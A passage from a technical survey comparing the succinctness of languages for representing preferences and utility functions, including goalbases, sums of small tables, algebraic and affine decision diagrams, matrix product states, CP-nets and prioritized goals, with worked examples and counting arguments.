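OR bids are hard to translate even into goalbases with general formulas. Evaluating an OR bid is NP-hard, while evaluating a goalbase is easy, so Uckelman concludes that no fast translation exists unless P = NP. This doesn't rule out a short translation that is slow to compute.

Some OR bids have no equivalent goalbase of polynomial size if, as is usually assumed, the hierarchy of complexity classes above NP doesn't collapse. Take n red, n green and n blue items, and add a permit for each of the n³ ways to choose one item of each colour. For each choice, an atomic bid offers 1 for the three items and their permit. A bundle with all the coloured items and some of the permits is worth n exactly when the permitted triples can cover every coloured item without overlapping. Deciding whether they can is an NP-complete problem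 called three-dimensional matching, and the permits in the bundle can encode any instance of it. With a goalbase of polynomial size for this one OR bid, we could quickly decide every instance of that size, which the assumption rules out.

Uckelman and Endriss do give a short translation, but it changes the outcomes. It makes a separate copy of an item for each bid that mentions it and adds a huge penalty for having two copies of the same item. The three bids from the earlier table become

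(p1 and q1, 5), (q2 and r1, 4), (r2, 2), (q1 and q2, −Ω), (r1 and r2, −Ω),

where Ω is a number larger than all the prices together. To value a bundle, one still has to decide which copy of each item the bidder gets, and that is the hard part of evaluating an OR bid.

### Prices inside formulas

Boutilier and Hoos (2001), in *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*, distinguish languages that combine items logically from those that combine bids. Their own language, which puts weights on parts of formulas, does both. In one of their examples, a shipment worth 50 fits either in two standard containers, a and b, or in one oversized container, c, whose convenience is worth another 5. The bid is ((a and b) or (c, 5), 50). The bidder pays 50 for a and b, or 55 for c.

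Bids in this language can be much shorter than in OR* when one item serves several purposes. Suppose a machine m can process the raw materials r1, …, rk, and each material has its own value but is worthless without the machine. Boutilier and Hoos write one part "m and ri" with its price for each material and join the parts with "or". Every part can use the same machine, because an item counts as present throughout the formula. In OR*, accepting a bid uses up the machine, so each nonempty set of materials needs its own atomic bid, which means 15 bids for four materials and more than a million for twenty.

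If the machine can process only one material, the bidder replaces "or" with a connective that counts only the most valuable part. Boutilier and Hoos's language therefore contains both the sum and the maximum, and the bidder chooses between them at each point in the formula. A bidder may also submit several formulas, but each item then counts towards only one of them. The bidder can therefore write any OR* bid in this language, without making it longer, by submitting each atomic bid as a separate formula.

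In *Solving Concisely Expressed Combinatorial Auction Problems*, Boutilier objected that no existing algorithm for choosing the winning bids used this logical structure. Uckelman reports that in Boutilier's experiments, an integer program built directly from the logical bids found the winners faster than one built from equivalent XOR bids.

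## Languages that exploit structure: sums of small tables and decision diagrams

Weighted goals and bids build a utility function from formulas. Two other families of languages start from tables. One replaces a huge table with many small ones, and the other keeps the whole table but stores repeated parts only once.

### Sums of small tables

Suppose someone decides for each of 20 evenings whether to go out. An evening out is worth 3 points after an evening at home, but only 1 point after another evening out. Each evening's value depends on at most two variables, so one table for each pair of neighbouring evenings is enough:

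| Pair of evenings | Out on neither | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| any later pair | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The later tables add no value for the first evening of the pair because the previous table has already counted it. Even if all 19 tables were different, they would contain only 19 × 4 = 76 numbers, while a full table over 20 variables has 1,048,576.

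In general, let Z1, …, Zm be groups of variables, which may overlap. A utility function has generalized additive independence (GAI) over these groups if it is a sum of one table per group:

u(X) = f1(X ∩ Z1) + … + fm(X ∩ Zm).

A table over g yes/no variables has 2^g entries, so the size of the largest group matters much more than the number of groups. With 20 variables in a row, groups of three neighbours need 18 × 8 = 144 numbers, and groups of ten need 11 × 1,024 = 11,264.

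If no group has more than k variables, the function is k-additive. Conversely, every k-additive function is a sum of tables over all the groups of k variables. But GAI also specifies which variables interact. A 2-additive function of 20 variables can have up to 190 interacting pairs, but the example has only 19.

Positive cubes are also compact when most interactions are missing. The evenings example takes 39 goals, with weight 3 for each evening out and −2 for each pair of neighbouring evenings out. Positive cubes never need more numbers than full tables, because Möbius inversion turns a table with 2^g entries into at most 2^g weights. Translating from cubes to tables can greatly increase the size. A bonus for having all 20 items is a single cube, but as a sum of full tables it needs a table over all 20 variables, with 2^20 entries. If the tables can leave out zeros, each remaining entry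 is a cube over the variables of its group, so the language is the same as that of general cubes.

### The condition on lotteries

Bacchus and Grove describe GAI in terms of choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A lottery's marginal on a group of variables is the probability of each combination of their values. A utility function is a sum of tables over the groups Z1, …, Zm if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginals on every group.

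In one of their examples, being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. One lottery gives each outcome a probability of 1/4. Another gives a probability of 1/2 to being both and 1/2 to being neither. The chances of health and of wealth are each 1/2 in both lotteries, but the expected utilities are 2 and 2.5. This person cares how health and wealth are combined, so a sum of separate tables for health and wealth can't represent the preference.

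One direction of the proof is easy. The expected utility of a sum of tables is the sum of the tables' expected values, and each of those depends only on the marginal on one group. For the other direction, Bacchus and Grove use a theorem that Peter Fishburn published in 1982. If there are finitely many outcomes, linear algebra is enough:

- The sums of tables over the given groups form a linear space. If u lies outside it, we can give each outcome X a number d(X) such that the sum of d(X) · f(X) is zero for every f in the space, but the sum of d(X) · u(X) is not.
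- Constant functions belong to the space, so the positive values of d and the negative ones have the same total size. After rescaling, the positive values form one lottery, and the negative ones, without their signs, form another.
- The space also contains the function that is 1 for one particular combination of values in a group and 0 otherwise. The two lotteries therefore have the same marginals on every group, but their expected utilities differ.

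For three items, we can use this condition to test whether tables over pairs are enough. One lottery picks at random among the four bundles with an even number of items, and the other among the four with an odd number. In both lotteries, any two items are equally likely to be both present, both absent, only the first present or only the second present. Under min(3, 2|X|), which is 2-additive, both lotteries have an expected utility of 2.25. Under min(2, |X|), the even lottery has an expected utility of 1.5 and the odd one 1.25, so that function needs a table over all three items.

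Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could find the right groups by comparing lotteries over all variables at once. They propose a simpler test, in which we fix all variables except two and ask whether the person cares how those two are correlated. We link two variables if the answer is ever yes. The groups are the maximal cliques of this graph, sets of variables that are all linked to each other and can't be extended. For the evenings, the graph is a line, and its maximal cliques are the 19 linked pairs.

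The simpler test can miss a short representation. Suppose all 190 pairs among 20 binary variables interact, but no larger groups do. Every variable is then linked to every other, so the only maximal clique contains all 20 variables, and a table for that clique has over a million entries. The same function can be written as a sum of 190 four-entry tables, with 760 entries in total.

*GAI-Networks*, by Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz, uses a different graph, in which each node is a group of variables and links join groups that share variables. In the evenings example, this graph is a line of 19 nodes, with one evening shared between neighbours. The paper's procedures for choosing and ranking outcomes all work on these networks.

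Sums of full tables cannot compactly represent parity, which is 1 for bundles with an even number of items and −1 for the rest. When parity is written as a weighted sum of positive cubes, the cube with all n atoms has a nonzero weight, so one of the groups must contain every variable, and its table has 2^n entries.

### Decision diagrams

Parity has a short description if we go through the items one at a time, because we only have to keep track of whether the number so far is even or odd. Decision diagrams exploit this kind of regularity. We can build one from a full table in three steps:

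1. Fix an order of the variables and draw a tree that branches on each of them in turn. Each of the 2^n paths ends in a leaf with the utility of that outcome.
2. Merge all leaves with the same number. Then, working upwards, merge any two nodes that ask about the same variable and whose branches lead to the same places.
3. Remove every node whose two branches lead to the same place, since its variable makes no difference there.

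The result is an algebraic decision diagram (ADD). For a given order, each function has exactly one. For min(3, 2|X|) with the order p, q, r, it has these decision nodes:

| Node | Items so far | If the item is absent | If the item is present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0 | go to q₀ | go to q₁ |
| q₀ | 0 | go to r₀ | go to r₁ |
| q₁ | 1 | go to r₁ | utility 3 |
| r₀ | 0 | utility 0 | utility 2 |
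| r₁ | 1 | utility 2 | utility 3 |

For the bundle {q}, the path goes from p to q₀ and then to r₁, and ends at 2. The bundle {p} also reaches r₁, because it makes no difference which of the first two items is present. The original tree had seven decision nodes and eight leaves, and the diagram has five decision nodes and three leaves.

The savings grow quickly with the number of items. For 20 items, the majority valuation, which is 1 for any set containing at least half of the items, took 184,756 atomic bids in OR*. A decision diagram needs 110 decision nodes and two leaves, because it just counts the items included so far and stops once the answer is certain.

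For parity, the diagram has one node for the first variable, two for each later variable ("even so far" and "odd so far") and two leaves. That makes 2n − 1 decision nodes for n variables, or 39 for 20 variables and 199 for 100. Parity over 100 variables needs at least 4 × 10^17 goals if the goals are cubes.

### Why the order matters

The paired variables, where a group needs one of two agents for every skill, show how much the order can matter. With ten skills, the formula is

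(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and … and (x19 or x20).

If the two agents for each skill are next to each other in the order, the diagram has one decision node per variable, or 20 in total. If x1 is present, the path skips x2 and goes to x3. If x1 and x2 are both absent, it goes straight to 0.

Suppose the diagram tests x1, x3, …, x19 first and their partners afterwards. After the first ten tests, any of the 2^10 = 1,024 sets of skills may still be missing. Each set places a different condition on the remaining agents, so we can't merge any of these cases, and the diagram has 2,046 decision nodes. For 50 skills, the good order takes 100 nodes and the bad one over 2 × 10^15.

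Unlike the size of a sum of tables, the size of an algebraic decision diagram (ADD) depends on the order of its variables. *noDice* (2026), a paper on programs that reason about probabilities, notes that finding the best order is NP-hard and that some functions have exponentially large ADDs in every order.

### Numbers on the edges

If item i adds 2^i points to a bundle's utility, the function can be written with n weighted atoms, but an algebraic decision diagram (ADD) needs 2^n leaves because no two bundles have the same utility. Sanner and McAllester (2005) give the example 4a + 2b + c in *Affine Algebraic Decision Diagrams (AADDs) and their Application to Structured Probabilistic Inference*. Its ADD has eight leaves and no merged parts. With 20 items, the ADD has 1,048,575 decision nodes and 1,048,576 leaves.

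However, the parts of this tree are very similar, because the remaining items add the same amounts whether or not the first item is present. We can merge such parts if we put numbers on the edges and add them up along the path. Both branches of each node then lead to the same next node, with 2^i on the branch for "present" and 0 on the other. The merged diagram has only n + 1 nodes, including the leaf, and 2n edges, as Fargier, Marquis and colleagues (2014) note in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Ordered Real-Valued Decision Diagrams*.

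Diagrams that combine edge numbers by a fixed operation are called semiring-labelled decision diagrams, or SLDDs. SLDD+ adds the numbers, and SLDD× multiplies them. Affine algebraic decision diagrams, or AADDs, put two numbers on each edge, one to add and one to multiply by. Vinkhuijzen, Coopmans and Laarman (2024), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Quantum Information*, list what lets each type merge two nodes. Here f and g are the functions of the remaining variables at those nodes, and a and p are constants:

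| Diagram | Merges the nodes if |
| --- | --- |
| ADD | f = g |
| SLDD+ | f = g + a |
| SLDD× | f = p · g |
| AADD | f = p · g + a |

SLDD+ can also represent the evenings example compactly. After each evening, the value of the remaining evenings depends only on whether the person went out that evening, apart from a constant for the points so far. Two nodes per evening are therefore enough, and the first evening needs only one.

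Suppose each item multiplies the utility by a different prime number, starting from 1 for the empty bundle. SLDD× needs one decision node per item, but SLDD+ needs 1,048,575 decision nodes for 20 items. This is because the remaining function after some choices is c · g, where c is the product so far, and c · g and c' · g never differ by just a constant if c and c' are different. Conversely, SLDD× needs 1,048,575 decision nodes for the additive function with item values 2^i, because c + g is never a multiple of c' + g for different sums c and c'. Both arguments work for every variable order, so SLDD+ and SLDD× are incomparable in succinctness.

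An AADD can represent either function with 20 decision nodes. If we add a sum over ten items to a product over ten others, an AADD still needs only 20, while SLDD+ and SLDD× each need more than a thousand.

Fargier, Marquis and colleagues report the following order for functions with nonnegative values:

- AADD is strictly more succinct than both SLDD+ and SLDD×.
- SLDD+ and SLDD× are each strictly more succinct than ADD.

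The comparison of AADD with ADD is credited to Sanner and McAllester, and the rest to *Semiring Labelled Decision Diagrams, Revisited* (Fargier, Marquis and Schmidt, 2013). The upward translations are simple and take linear time. For example, an ADD becomes an SLDD+ if we move each leaf's number to the edges that enter it, write 0 on all other edges and merge the leaves. Diagrams that take the maximum or minimum of the edge numbers, instead of their sum, have no important size advantage over ADDs, because they translate back into ADDs with at most polynomial growth.

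Even AADDs can be much longer than a list of positive cubes. Let f be the function with values 2^i again, and take its square. This is a 2-additive function, so for 20 items it needs only 210 positive cubes. If the items so far are worth c and the remaining ones g, the utility is

(c + g)^2 = g^2 + 2cg + c^2.

The term 2cg changes with c, and no constants p and a can compensate for this change while at least two items remain. An AADD therefore can't merge any nodes until the last item, and it has 524,288 decision nodes whatever the order of the items. Fargier and colleagues use a similar function, f × (2^(n+1) − f), to show that the product of two functions with small SLDD+ diagrams can require an exponentially large one.

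### From counting cases to measuring rank

The functions (c + g)^2 differ for different values of c, but each is a linear combination of the same three functions, g^2, g and 1. Matrix product states, which physicists use to describe quantum systems, exploit this. They have two matrices for each variable, one for "present" and one for "absent". To find a bundle's utility, we choose the matching matrix for each variable and multiply them in order. The first matrix has one row and the last has one column, so the result is a single number.

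For example, multiplying a matrix with rows (1, a) and (0, 1) by one with rows (1, b) and (0, 1) gives a matrix with rows (1, a + b) and (0, 1). Multiplying a sequence of such matrices therefore adds up numbers, and 152 matrix entries are enough to represent the function that adds up the values 2^i of the chosen items when there are 20 items. The square of this function needs matrices with at most three rows and columns, which have at most 336 entries in total.

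The size of the matrices depends on the rank of a grid of utilities. To form the grid, we split the variable order at some point and give each assignment of values to the earlier variables a row and each assignment to the later ones a column. An ADD has to distinguish all the different rows. With matrices, we need only enough rows to produce the others by scaling and adding, and the rank is the smallest number of rows that suffices.

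Vinkhuijzen and colleagues prove that matrix product states are strictly more succinct than SLDD×, whatever order the diagram uses. Two short arguments extend this to other languages in this report's comparison:

- In an AADD, every row of the grid is a multiple of some node's function plus a constant. The rank is therefore at most the number of nodes at the cut plus one. Since the square of f has a low rank but needs a huge AADD, matrix products are strictly more succinct than AADDs.
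- A cube is a product of separate conditions on single variables, so its grid has rank 1 at every cut. A sum of m weighted cubes has rank at most m, so matrix products are at least as succinct as cubes. Parity also has rank 1, so they are strictly more succinct.

General formulas can still be exponentially shorter than matrix products. An example uses an expander, a network where each point has few links but any division into two halves cuts a large share of the links. The points are items, and a bundle is worth 1 if it contains at least one end of every link. A formula of linear length can express this function. But in any order of the items, a cut in the middle separates the two ends of many links that are far apart from one another. When all other items are present, these linked pairs behave like the paired variables in the bad order, and each pair doubles the rank.

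A decision diagram can replace the variable order with a tree that repeatedly splits the variables into two groups until each variable is alone. Bova (2016), in *SDDs Are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, proves that these tree-based diagrams, called sentential decision diagrams, can be exponentially smaller than ordered ones for functions that take only the values 0 and 1.

de Colnet and Szeider (2026), in *Factor Rank*, combine trees with rank, again for values 0 and 1. Their main example of the savings is the hidden weighted bit function. If k of n numbered items are present, the function is 1 if item number k is among them, and 0 otherwise. Whatever tree we use, for infinitely many n some cut has exponentially many different rows, so a tree diagram that counts rows is exponentially large.

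The rank, however, is never more than n + 2. Suppose a cut puts s items on one side and n − s on the other. If item k is on the second side, we only need to know how many items are present on the first side, and that count has s + 1 possible values. If item k is on the first side, we only need the count for the second side, which has n − s + 1 possible values. The total is n + 2, or 102 for 100 items.

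Rank-based representations usually have the drawback that two sets of matrices can look completely different and still represent the same function. De Colnet and Szeider avoid this by choosing the rows with a fixed rule, so each function has exactly one representation for a given tree. They have checked their core results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

*Generalized LIMDDs* (2026) studies another way to extend the merging rules for quantum states, in which a diagram merges two parts if some transformation from a chosen group, such as flipping certain bits, turns one into the other. Depending on the state, these diagrams can be exponentially smaller or larger than matrix product states, as Vinkhuijzen and colleagues had shown for an earlier version of the diagrams.

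### Matching the language to the function

The following table compares five functions of 20 variables. It uses one table per interacting group, and the good order for the paired variables.

| Function | Full tables: entries | Positive cubes: goals | ADD: decision nodes | AADD: decision nodes | Matrix products: entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sum of 2^i | 40 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 152 |
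| square of that sum | 760 | 210 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 | at most 336 |
| product of primes | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 40 |
| parity | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| paired variables | 1,048,576 | 59,049 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

A function can be written compactly in a language whose building blocks match some regularity in the function. Small tables and positive cubes work well when only small groups of variables interact, however many different utility values there are. An ADD works well when many assignments to the first variables leave the same function of the remaining ones, even if all the variables interact. Putting numbers on the edges helps when these remaining functions differ only by an added constant or a constant factor, and using matrices helps when they are all linear combinations of a few functions.

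Merging also requires these regularities to hold exactly. Sanner and McAllester found that rounding errors of about 10^−15 could keep a program from recognising equal nodes and make a diagram exponentially larger, so their program treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than about 10^−9. A person's estimates have far larger errors. If someone estimated a million utilities one by one, hardly any parts of the diagram would match, even if the person's preferences were perfectly regular. It is therefore better to settle on the structure first and then ask only for the numbers it needs.

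## Languages for rankings without numbers

Someone who knows what each flight offers needs only a ranking to choose one. Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2012) point out in *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* that rankings are also easier to obtain, because users can give simple statements of preference more readily than numbers. Users' time is also limited, and Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* that a customer's whole session with a recommendation program should typically last at most 20 minutes.

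Leaving out the numbers doesn't make an explicit list any shorter. With 20 yes/no variables, a complete ranking still lists 1,048,576 outcomes. People may also leave some pairs unranked, which is different from calling them equally good. A single ordered list can't show which pairs are unranked, and recording every pair separately would take about 550 billion entries.

### All else being equal

The statement "I prefer ice cream to cake" compares sets of outcomes, so it needs an interpretation. *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back* (Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson, 2010) traces the usual one to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. On this reading, an outcome with ice cream and no cake is better than one with cake and no ice cream if the two are otherwise the same.

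Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) describe in *CP-nets*, consist of such statements about single variables. The following example simplifies one from Fargier and Mengin. A traveller chooses when to leave, where to go and how to get there, and has these preferences, all else being equal:

- leaving now rather than next month
- Rome rather than Vienna
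- flying rather than driving if leaving now, but driving rather than flying if leaving next month

In a CP-net, an arrow runs from one variable to another if preferences over the second variable's values depend on the value of the first. In this example, the only arrow runs from the date to the means of transport. Each variable has a table with one line for every combination of values of the variables that point to it, so the tables in this net have four lines in total.

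Each line compares holidays that differ in one variable, and we can chain these comparisons. For example, flying to Rome now is better than driving there now, which is better than driving there next month. The eight holidays form 28 pairs, and the net ranks 22 of them. In each of the other six, the Vienna holiday has a better combination of date and transport than the Rome holiday. For instance, the net doesn't determine whether the traveller would rather fly to Vienna now or drive to Rome now.

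Fargier and Mengin study a richer language that can settle such questions. Its statements may change several variables at once, and they may declare some variables irrelevant instead of equal. Three more statements rank all six pairs:

- "I would rather leave now, whatever the city and the transport" ranks four of them.
- "If I leave now, I would rather fly to Vienna than drive to Rome" ranks the fifth.
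- "If I leave next month, I would rather drive, whatever the city" ranks the sixth.

CP-nets also cannot express some complete rankings. Suppose someone ranks having both gloves first, then neither, then only the left, then only the right. A CP-net can rank one outcome above another only if a chain of single changes, each for the worse, leads from the first to the second. No such chain can start from only the left glove, because adding the right glove or removing the left one is an improvement. Bigot and colleagues note that most complete rankings have no acyclic CP-net, meaning one in which no variable depends on itself, directly or through others.

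### Goals with priorities and distances

Rankings can also come from goals. With penalties, an outcome is better the lower the total weight of the goals it violates. Weighted goals under summation produce the same ranking, because the weights of the satisfied and violated goals together add up to the same total for every outcome.

With distance-based goals, the penalty also depends on how badly an outcome fails a goal. The penalty is the goal's weight times the outcome's distance from the goal, which is the smallest number of variables that would have to change to satisfy it. If "lime and mango" has weight 5, the penalty is 5 for a bundle with only lime and 10 for an empty bundle. With ordinary penalties, it would be 5 for both.

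Prioritized goals need no weights, because no number of less important goals can make up for a more important one. Suppose a holiday must above all fit the budget, and being near the sea and having a direct flight are equally important lesser goals. Trip A is affordable and near the sea, B is affordable and direct, C is only affordable, and D is near the sea and direct but too expensive. Three rules are common:

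- Best-out looks only at the most important goal that each trip violates. A, B and C tie, and D is last.
- Discrimin looks only at the goals on which two trips differ, and prefers the trip that satisfies the most important of these. If each trip satisfies one of them, it leaves the pair unranked. A and B are unranked, and both are better than C, which is better than D.
- Leximin counts the satisfied goals at each level of importance, starting at the top. A and B tie, followed by C and then D.

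### Which languages translate into which

Coste-Marquis and colleagues compared these five languages with three others. One consists of "all else being equal" statements about arbitrary formulas. The other two use conditional goals such as "if it rains, ideally I stay home", which means that I stay home in all of the best rainy outcomes. Many rankings can satisfy the same list of goals. The standard version keeps only the comparisons that all these rankings share, while System Z selects the one ranking that places every outcome as high as the goals permit.

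| Language | Rankings it can express |
| --- | --- |
| penalties, distances, best-out, leximin, System Z | all complete rankings, with or without ties |
| discrimin, "all else being equal" statements | all rankings, including those with unranked pairs |
| standard conditional goals | not even all complete rankings |

Best-out and System Z have short translations into each other and into every other language on the list except standard conditional goals. Penalties, distances, leximin, discrimin and "all else being equal" statements are all strictly more succinct than these two, and the proof needs no unproved assumptions. One example is the ranking of outcomes by their value as binary numbers, which has 1,048,576 levels when there are 20 variables. Penalties can express it with 20 goals, weighted 1, 2, 4 and so on. Best-out needs 1,048,575 goals, because it can distinguish at most one more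 level than it has goals.

Discrimin can also be exponentially shorter than "all else being equal" statements. An example is the ranking in which opposite outcomes, those that differ in every variable, tie and all other pairs are unranked. Discrimin can express this ranking with two equally important goals, "x1 equals xi" and "x1 differs from xi", for each variable xi other than x1. With 20 variables, that makes 38 goals. Opposite outcomes satisfy the same goals, and any other two outcomes each satisfy a goal that the other violates. An "all else being equal" statement of indifference can cover only one opposite pair, because a statement covering two would also tie outcomes that aren't opposite. The ranking therefore needs 524,288 such statements, one for each opposite pair.

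Leximin translates into penalties if each goal gets a weight greater than that of all less important goals together. Coste-Marquis and colleagues left open whether penalties have a short translation into leximin, but one exists. We can write the total weight of the satisfied goals as a binary number and make "this digit is 1" a goal for each digit, with earlier digits more important. These goals are short because formulas of polynomial length can add up a list of numbers. Penalties and leximin are therefore equally succinct.

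This translation has only one goal at each level, so discrimin produces the same ranking from it. Coste-Marquis and colleagues had proved that penalties have no short translation into discrimin if every goal must be a conjunction of clauses. Their proof uses the ranking by number of true variables. To produce that ranking, the goals must express "more than half of the variables are true", which requires an exponentially long conjunction of clauses. General formulas can express it without this exponential length.

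### Hardness that preprocessing can't remove

Coste-Marquis and colleagues show that distances are strictly more succinct than penalties and leximin if an unproved assumption holds. They use the idea, mentioned earlier in connection with Cadoli and colleagues, that some questions stay hard even after unlimited preprocessing.

The hard problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of clauses with three literals each can all be true together. For problems with m variables, we build one goal that can encode every possible list:

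- For each of the m variables, there are two atoms, "yes" and "no". For each possible clause, there is a switch.
- The goal is true if exactly one of "yes" and "no" is true for every variable, and these choices satisfy every clause whose switch is on.
- To encode a particular list, take the outcome in which its switches are on and all the "yes" and "no" atoms are false.

Reaching the goal from there requires changing at least one atom for each variable, so the distance is at least m. It is exactly m if all the clauses can be true together. Otherwise at least one switch must also change, so the distance is at least m + 1. The outcome with every switch off always has distance m, so the list is satisfiable exactly when its outcome ranks as high as that one. The goal's length grows only like m³, and for m = 20 there are 9,120 possible clauses.

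Suppose the ranking had a penalty goalbase of polynomial size. Finding it might take an extremely long time, but we would need to find it only once for each m. We could then solve any 3-SAT problem of that size quickly by comparing the total penalties of two outcomes. Complexity theorists consider this impossible because it would collapse the hierarchy of complexity classes above NP. Assuming that the hierarchy doesn't collapse is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Comparing two outcomes is also quick with leximin and discrimin, so under the same assumption neither has a short translation of distances.

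Coste-Marquis and colleagues note that the argument still applies if the translation may change the outcomes as well as the goals.

### What conditional statements lose under restrictions

Fargier and Mengin's map starts with the rich language from the holiday example and shows what each restriction costs. If conditions must be conjunctions of literals, the language can still express every ranking, but some descriptions become exponentially longer. Their example reuses the formula for the paired variables:

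(x1 or y1) and (x2 or y2) and … and (xn or yn).

A person prefers z to "not z" if this formula is true and the reverse if it is false, and also prefers each xi and yi to be false. General conditions can express this in 2n + 2 statements, but conjunctions need a separate statement for each of the 2^n ways to make exactly one variable in every pair true. Chaining statements doesn't help, because each step must be a change for the worse. A chain would have to make further variables true and could never make them false again, since that would be an improvement. With ten pairs, the condition therefore takes 1,024 statements instead of one.

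Requiring all unmentioned variables to be equal can lengthen the description even more. "I prefer y, whatever the values of x1 to xn" is a single statement, but expressing it without "whatever the values" takes 3^n statements, because each must specify exactly which variables change and how. Each of the n variables can stay the same, go from true to false, or go from false to true. For ten variables, that makes 59,049 statements.

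CP-nets are less succinct still, because each variable's table needs a line for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Suppose someone wants y only if 20 other variables are all true. Twenty-one separate statements can express this, one for the case where all 20 are true and one for each variable that might be false. The CP-net's table for y has 1,048,576 lines.

*An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (Fargier, Mengel and Mengin, 2023) adds utility functions written as sums of small tables to the map. It studies which rankings these functions can express, and how hard it is to answer questions about them or transform them, for example by fixing the value of a variable.

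### From rankings back to numbers

Many utility functions produce the same ranking, and some are much shorter than others. The function that multiplies a bundle's utility by a different prime for each item needed 1,048,576 positive cubes for 20 items. If only the ranking matters, we can replace that function with its logarithm, which is a sum of 20 item values, and round those values finely enough to keep the order. This changes the differences between utilities, so it may change choices between gambles.

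A CP-net leaves even more freedom. A utility function is consistent with it if every outcome that the net ranks higher gets a higher number, and the unranked pairs may go either way. Brafman and colleagues prove that every acyclic CP-net has a consistent utility function made of one small table per variable, which covers only that variable and those it depends on. For yes/no variables, a simple construction shows why:

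- Start with the variables that no other variable depends on, and give each a point for its preferred value.
- Then work backwards. The preferred value of each variable gets one point more than all the variables that depend directly on it get together.
- Changing a variable for the worse loses its points, and the variables that depend on it can gain back at most one point less. The total therefore always falls.

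In the holiday example, leaving now is worth 2 points, Rome is worth 1, and the preferred means of transport for the chosen date is worth 1. Other values also fit the net. With Rome at half a point, the function ranks the holidays exactly as the traveller's three extra statements do, but with Rome at ten points, it reverses the order of all six pairs that the net left open. Choosing the values therefore involves decisions that the traveller never made.

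Brafman and colleagues find the numbers by solving a system of linear inequalities, so they can add information as it arrives. They prove that the tables need no extra variables when a user says that one variable is always more important than another. If the relative importance depends on other variables, the tables have to include those too. They leave open whether every consistent set of statements with cyclic dependencies has a compact utility function.

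They tested the method on real flights between New York and Boston with simulated users. The program showed ten flights, the user picked the best, and the program added nine inequalities, one for each flight not picked. It identified the best flight immediately in 73% of cases and within three rounds in 89%. It took many more rounds when it modeled utility as a sum of single-variable values. The simulated users' utility functions had exactly the structure that the program assumed, so real users would probably need more rounds.

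The compact structure can fail if users also rank particular outcomes directly, as Brafman and Domshlak (2008) show in *Graphically structured value-function compilation*. For example, someone wants tea, coffee and milk, each regardless of the others. This CP-net has no arrows, so a value for each item is enough to represent it. The person then adds that tea alone is better than coffee alone, but coffee with milk is better than tea with milk. The two comparisons don't contradict each other or the net, but no item values fit both. The first requires tea to be worth more than coffee, and the second requires the opposite, because milk adds the same amount to both sides. Adding a table with a bonus for having coffee and milk together lets the values fit both comparisons, but the original net doesn't show that those two items interact.

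## Limits that hold in every language

Parity is short as a decision diagram and very long in positive cubes, while some sums of item values are short in positive cubes and very long as decision diagrams. No language, even one yet to be invented, can be short for every utility function, because there are more utility functions than short descriptions.

### Counting descriptions

There are 2^(2^n) utility functions that take only the values 0 and 1, because each of the 2^n outcomes can have either value. Expressions in any language can be written as strings of bits, which is how a computer stores them.

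- There are 2^m strings of exactly m bits, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1 strings of fewer than m bits.
- A description that is more than k bits shorter than 2^n bits has fewer than 2^n − k bits. There are fewer than 2^(2^n − k) of these.
- Each string describes at most one function, so the share of functions with such a description is less than 2^(2^n − k) / 2^(2^n) = 1/2^k.

A plain list of a function's values, in a fixed order of the bundles, takes exactly 2^n bits. For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 bits, or 128 kilobytes, and the number of possible functions has 315,653 digits. Fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the list, and fewer than one in a million has one more than 20 bits shorter. In any language, then, the list can be shortened by at most a few bits for nearly all functions.

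The explicit form is longer than the list because it names each outcome. A typical function of this kind has about 524,288 outcomes worth 1, and naming each one takes 20 bits, for a total of over ten million bits.

The limit also applies to logical formulas. To write a formula with m atoms over twenty variables, we choose one of 40 literals for each atom, "and" or "or" for each connective, and one of fewer than 4^m ways to place the brackets, so there are fewer than 320^m formulas. For m = 125,000 this bound is about 2^1,040,241, a tiny fraction of the 2^1,048,576 functions with values 0 and 1, so almost every such function needs a formula with more than 125,000 atoms.

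Arbitrary real weights don't get around the limit, even though a single real number can have infinitely many digits. If we fix m formulas and vary only their weights, the resulting functions form a space of at most m dimensions, while all utility functions form a space of 2^n dimensions. Up to equivalence, there are only finitely many ways to choose the formulas, so when m is less than 2^n, the resulting spaces can't cover all utility functions, just as finitely many lines can't fill a plane. If someone draws each of the 1,048,576 utilities at random from a continuous range, the probability that fewer than 1,048,576 weighted goals can represent them is zero, whatever formulas the language allows.

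### Expressivity against compactness

A language that can express every utility function needs long descriptions for almost all of them. By contrast, a 2-additive function, in which only pairs of items interact, never needs more than 211 numbers for twenty items. At 32 bits a number, that is 6,752 bits, while a full table takes 33,554,432. Descriptions in the language of pairs are always short because it can express at most 2^6,752 of the 2^33,554,432 functions that a table can represent.

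An expressive language can still describe simple functions briefly. Suppose the first bit indicates whether a list of 211 numbers or a full table follows. This language can express every function, and it adds only one bit to the description of a 2-additive function. With a thousand favoured classes instead of one, indicating the format takes ten bits. The designer can choose which functions get short descriptions but can't increase the number of short descriptions available.

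The counting argument also doesn't show that anyone's actual preferences need a long description. It applies to utility functions picked at random, and people presumably don't form their preferences at random for each bundle.

### A test for whole classes

Economists usually assume a class of utility functions rather than a particular one, such as all functions in which an item never adds more value to a larger bundle. Counting the functions in a class can show whether any language has short descriptions for all of them. Qiu and colleagues call a class of valuations succinct if it has at most 2^poly(m) members, where m is the number of items and poly(m) is some polynomial in m. If a class has more members than that, no language can describe every member briefly, because there aren't enough short strings. Every succinct class has short descriptions in some language, because we can number its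 members and use the numbers as descriptions. Succinctness concerns only the length of descriptions, so looking up a numbered function might still take extremely long.

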